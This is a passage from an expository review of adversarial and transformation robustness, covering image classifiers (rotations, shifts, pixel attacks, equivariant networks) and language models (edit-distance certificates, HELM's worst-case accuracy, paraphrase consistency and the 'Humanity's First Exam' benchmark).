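They also offer a proof, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. Suppose pixel attacks make a classifier fail on at most a share η of inputs, and one strong feature matches the class with probability p. The theorem limits accuracy after a random turn, and they argue that with only half turns this limit falls to the level of guessing as η approaches 0 and p approaches 1/2. But η and p can't approach those values together. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − η, while a step in the proof requires it to be at most ηp/(1 − p). Both can be true only if η is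 at least 1 − p. With four quarter turns, η = 5% and p = 95%, the theorem only limits accuracy to at most 98.75%, which shows little conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

### Equivariant networks under geometric attack

If a network's features rotate with the image, the network should need less training to handle rotations. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They measured how often a correct answer changed, averaged over all the transformations they tried.

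On MNIST, combined rotations and shifts fooled an ordinary network 6.2% of the time and a network equivariant to quarter turns 3.4% of the time. They fooled a different design, equivariant to rotations by any angle, 20.5% of the time. On ImageNet, rotation equivariance lowered the rate from 6.8% to 5.7% but made the network slightly more vulnerable to shifts alone.

Dumont and colleagues' largest improvement was on CIFAR-10, where equivariance reduced the success rate of rotations from 77.9% to 52.1%. These figures are hard to trust, because shifts of up to 3 pixels fooled their ordinary network 88.8% of the time, while Engstrom and colleagues' standard network still classified 88.5% of images correctly after random shifts over the same range. Dumont and colleagues also report that birds were the only class for which the transformations rarely fooled the network, and conclude that it had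 learned nearly invariant features for birds. A network that classified almost every transformed image as a bird would produce the same pattern, so there may have been an error in how the images were processed.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) ran a harder test in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, using the grid of 775 transformations with rotations of up to 30°. The equivariant network in the table handles quarter turns and reflections by design.

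| Network and training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Worst transformation on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Equivariant, standard | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary, random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Equivariant, random rotations and shifts | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |

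Equivariance alone helped only a little, probably because the network handles quarter turns exactly but not rotations of 30°. It added about 13 points when combined with random rotations in training.

The best method in the table uses an ordinary network and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss on the altered image + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where D measures how far the output probabilities for the altered image x′ differ from those for the original x, and λ sets how much this counts. Ordinary worst-of-10 training only rewards the correct label on x′, whereas the penalty directly rewards giving both images the same output. It removed about a fifth of the remaining errors with little extra computation.

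The penalty method improved spatial robustness on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, raising accuracy under the grid from 18.9% with standard training to 92.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly on SVHN, from 95.5% to 96.1%, but it fell by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues prove that spatial robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy if the images divide into separate families, each containing the transformed versions of one image, and all images in a family share a label. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent every invariant function. Images of house numbers fit the condition on families fairly well, because they already appear at many angles and no rotation of up to 30° changes the digit. The proof doesn't extend to pixel balls, because the balls around different images can overlap and so don't form separate families. It also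 concerns only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show whether spatial training reduces pixel robustness.

### Equivariant layers against pixel attacks

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, claim that equivariant layers also protect a network against pixel attacks, without adversarial training. Their strongest result is on CIFAR-10, for a ten-layer network whose convolutional layers are all equivariant. At ε = 0.01, it scored 73.0% under FGSM, an attack that takes one step along the gradient, and 65.0% under PGD.

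This would be impressive for a network without adversarial training, but the test was mild. An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual budget, and the main experiments go only slightly beyond 8/255. FGSM and PGD both follow gradients, so a design meant to smooth gradients especially needs a test such as AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search.

The study's results on corrupted images are much weaker. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that already had one of 19 corruptions, such as blur or fog. At ε = 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy. One equivariant design reached 13.6%, but the three others scored about 3%. One of those three had been the most robust of the five main designs on clean pictures. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual limit, the best design averaged 0.8%.

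Their theory doesn't establish the benefit either. It shows that the gradient of an equivariant network has the same length at an image and at its rotated copies. Resistance to pixel changes is then the same at every angle, but it may be uniformly poor. In their analysis, the network remains sensitive to changes that don't resemble a rotation, which include most pixel attacks.

Dumont and colleagues found no significant gain in robustness when they tested their equivariant networks against two pixel attacks, FGSM and DeepFool. Both attacks fooled the networks almost completely in nearly every case. There is reasonably good evidence that equivariance helps against geometric changes, at least when the training images are also rotated, but the claim that it helps against pixel attacks needs stronger tests.

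### How much of the conflict comes from training

Tramèr and Boneh's proof applies to every possible classifier in its toy task. The shortfall of five to eight points in their image experiments is only an observation about particular networks. On CIFAR-10, they describe a way to avoid part of it. A system could check pictures for the black areas that rotations and shifts leave at the edges, send pictures that have them to the spatial specialist, and send the rest to the pixel specialist. It would score about 76.8% averaged over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the best jointly trained network. The system would fail against an attacker who combines spatial and pixel changes, but it shows that the joint networks hadn't reached the highest possible average score.

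The joint CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images. They had enough capacity to fit the training set but lacked robustness on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized examples because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. More training data might reduce the shortfall, as it has for pixel robustness alone.

The mixture of training examples can matter more than the choice of attack. Rowe and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network only on images that combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, all at full strength, and it scored 19.4% against that same combination. Another network, trained on a random mixture of pixel changes, rotations with shifts, and combinations of the two, scored 35.3% against the combination and also did better against each attack alone. A poor choice of training examples can therefore reduce both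 kinds of robustness at once, which a trade-off between them would not explain.

The order of training may matter too. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on shifted images and then against pixel attacks at 8/255, and found that the second stage removed the stability under shifts gained in the first. They present this as further evidence of a trade-off. But Rowe and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of change together, and those networks kept most of their robustness to each, so some of the loss probably came from training in two stages.

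## The two definitions applied to text

Both definitions of robustness apply to text, but a sentence has no pixel values to subtract, so the size of a change needs another measure. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance ball of radius r contains every text within r edits of the original. Words come in a fixed order, so a computer can find this distance quickly, unlike the edit distance between graphs. The unit can be a character, a word or a token, one of the short pieces into which language models split text. The table lists edit counts for changes to "The drug is safe".

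| Altered sentence | Word edits | Character edits | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe | 1 | 4 | no |
| The drug is unsafe | 1 | 2 | no |
| The durg is safe | 1 | 2 | yes |
| THE DRUG IS SAFE | 4 | 12 | yes |
| This medicine poses no danger | 5 | 20 | yes |

Inserting "not" takes one word edit and reverses the meaning, while the paraphrase replaces every word and keeps the meaning, so any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the negation. The smallest such radius, five word edits, also includes every possible sentence of one to five words, even unrelated ones such as "Bananas are yellow".

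Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. "Drug" and "medicine" have different spellings but can have similar vectors. However, models learn these vectors from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites that appear in similar contexts, such as "safe" and "dangerous", can also have similar vectors. Insertions are also a problem, because adding "not" moves "safe" from fourth place to fifth and the two sentences no longer match up word by word. Huang and colleagues note that proofs in embedding space typically don't cover even a few insertions or deletions.

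### Named transformations of text

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a benchmark known as HELM, alter test questions with a fixed recipe:

1. Put everything in lower case.
2. Contract phrases where possible, so "it is" becomes "it's".
3. Misspell each word with probability 0.1, using Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Words that aren't on the list stay as they are.
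4. Replace each space with one to three spaces.

The recipe relies on these changes preserving the meaning. They nearly always do, though lowercasing turns "US" into "us" and "Polish" into "polish".

Paraphrase has no such recipe, so researchers produce it with a learned model, as with snow in a photograph, and then have to check the result. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two versions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two different models as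 judges, each without access to the other's verdict.

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is the cleanest of these transformations. The 24 reorderings of four options form a group, so each has an exact inverse, which most image rotations lack. If the correct option moves from A to C, the correct letter changes too, so a model that answers in letters should be equivariant. An evaluator can translate each letter back into the option's text before comparing answers. Reordering preserves the question's meaning unless an option refers to others by position, as "both A and B" does.

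### Paired tests and worst-case accuracy

A model that answers "yes" to every question about drug safety would pass any test that only checks whether its answers stay the same under paraphrases and typos. Liang and colleagues therefore use two kinds of test. Invariance tests apply the recipe above, and the answer should stay the same, while equivariance tests change the meaning, and the answer should change. This use of "equivariance" is looser than the one for rotations, because no general rule gives the new answer and a person has to supply it.

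HELM tests equivariance with contrast sets, which a dataset's creators write by altering its test questions. It has contrast sets for only two of its tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative), and it keeps only the alterations that change the correct answer. A model that calls a drug safe both before and after someone inserts "not" into the text would fail such a test, and its mistake is the textual form of an invariance adversarial example.

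HELM scores a model by its worst result on each question. If question i has versions x_i1, x_i2 and so on, with correct answers y_i1, y_i2 and so on, then

worst-case accuracy = average over i of [ min over j of s(f(x_ij), y_ij) ],

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model faces three questions in three versions each. It gets all versions of one question right and two of the three versions of each of the others. Its average accuracy is 7/9, or 78%, but its worst-case accuracy is 33%.

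Adding versions can lower this score but never raise it, so results based on different numbers of versions aren't comparable. Testing a few versions also gives only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under a thorough search for versions that make it fail. Liang and colleagues ruled out such a search because it takes too many queries.

Even so, the drops could be large. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA fell from 72.6% to 38.9%, although it had the third-highest ordinary accuracy. The models in that study are long obsolete, but *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes of spacing still lowered accuracy by several points, even for the largest models it tested. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier work in which strong open models did much worse under the least favourable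 wording, and it was often hard to predict which wording that would be.

### Proofs for edit distance

Randomized smoothing works for text if the classifier deletes tokens instead of adding noise. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it from two classes to many. The classifier makes many copies of the text, deletes each token of each copy with probability p, labels what remains, and returns the most common label.

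Suppose a share μ of the copies get the winning label, and someone inserts one word into the text. The classifier deletes that word from each copy with probability p, and the copies without it have the same distribution as copies of the original. The label's share is therefore at least pμ.

Now suppose someone replaces a word. The old word is missing from a share p of the original copies, and these match the altered copies from which the new word is missing. In the worst case, the remaining 1 − p of the original copies all voted for the label and none of their replacements do. The label then keeps at least μ − (1 − p), and after r replacements it keeps at least

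μ − (1 − p^r).

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this bound is 54% after five replacements and 48% after six. Insertions and deletions lower it less, so the label provably keeps its majority after any five edits. In practice μ is estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

Deleting 90% of a four-word sentence usually leaves nothing, but a long review can lose that much and still be recognizably angry. Huang and colleagues therefore delete a larger share of longer texts. For example, keeping 20 tokens on average means deleting 80% of a 100-token text and 98% of a 1,000-token text. They tested this on Yelp reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news, using RoBERTa, an older language model. The mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average over earlier methods, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2%.

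They also report that the median number of texts that a proof covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to only about five more edits. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so in a text of 200 tokens each further edit multiplies the count by up to roughly ten million.

The choice of ball is a bigger limitation. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A full paraphrase of a long text will usually lie far outside the certified radius, while a negation lies inside it. If a classifier labels "The drug is safe" correctly, a certificate with a radius of one edit proves that it gives "The drug is not safe" the same label, which is wrong. The assumption that labels stay the same is much safer for spam, where changing a few words rarely changes the correct label. It can fail for film reviews, since HELM's contrast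 sets include reviews that people edited to change the correct label.

These proofs also measure distance in tokens, and a single typo can split a word into several tokens. Some other methods cover only substitutions, so their proofs don't apply to an inserted "not". A vote over labels doesn't extend in any obvious way to free-form answers, which most people now want from language models.

### Steady averages and changing answers

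For free-form answers the evidence comes from tests. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. They turned off random sampling, so that differences between answers would come from the wording. GPT-4.1, the study's most accurate model on factual questions but now several generations old, had these results:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions on which the grade varied |
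|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Average accuracy hardly moved on SimpleQA, but the grade changed with the wording on three questions in ten, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. (On the two factual benchmarks a grade can also be "not attempted", so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer.)

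Faulty paraphrases may cause some of this instability. If 4% of paraphrases slightly change the question's meaning and each question has five paraphrases, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase, which is more than the 15% in the table for GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change under stricter checks with several judges, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of the instability, but the exact percentages for mathematics may be somewhat inaccurate.

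Larger Qwen3 models gave more consistent answers, as did models that reasoned step by step, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency. Asking GPT-4.1 to paraphrase each question before answering raised its accuracy on part of SimpleQA from 39.4% to 41.8%. For GPT-3.5, the same method raised correct answers from 9.2% to 12.3% and wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it mostly led the model to guess more often.

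*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. Shifting the answer options lowered accuracy. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, was about as accurate with the wrong slide, or none, as with the right one, so its stability is little reason to prefer it.

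Paraphrases written by a language model may also be an easy test. *Brittlebench* suggests that they can standardize the language and simplify questions, which would help explain why typos and spacing changes lowered performance more than paraphrases did in its results.

### Separating chance from wording

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Suppose one model always answers three of four wordings correctly and always fails on the fourth, while another answers each wording correctly three times in four. Both score 75%, but only the first is sensitive to wording. Taking the most common answer over many tries at each wording would correct the second model's errors but not the first's.

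If p_j is the chance of a right answer to wording j, and p is the average of these chances, then

p(1 − p) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of the p_j.

The average measures randomness within each wording, and the variance measures differences between wordings. Both models have a total of 0.1875, which comes entirely from the variance for the model that fails on one wording and entirely from the average for the other. With only a few tries per wording, chance alone makes the estimated p_j differ, so an evaluator has to allow for that before attributing the differences to the wording.

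Faghih and colleagues turned off sampling, which isolates the effect of wording but tests a setting that many users never encounter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* kept sampling on and ran each of 262 paraphrased questions four times. In each question, the model chooses which of two things to protect, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. Across four models, paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices. The comparison used average rates, so opposite shifts on different questions could have cancelled out.

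*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets a stricter test for the largest recent models. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Each family is based on a seed question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in a row.

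The top five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of families, while the weakest model passed 18.6%. People averaged 90.8% on a single try at the seed questions, so the best models are now at least as accurate as people here, but still less reliable on easy questions than one would like.

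If Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would pass 0.978^16, or about 70%, of families. It passes more than that, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families rather than come from evenly spread sampling noise. These errors may not come from wording, because the variants also change objects or layout, which can make one member of a family harder than the rest. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with images and 228 with text alone, so the headline score measures how well models read pictures more than how well they handle rephrased text.
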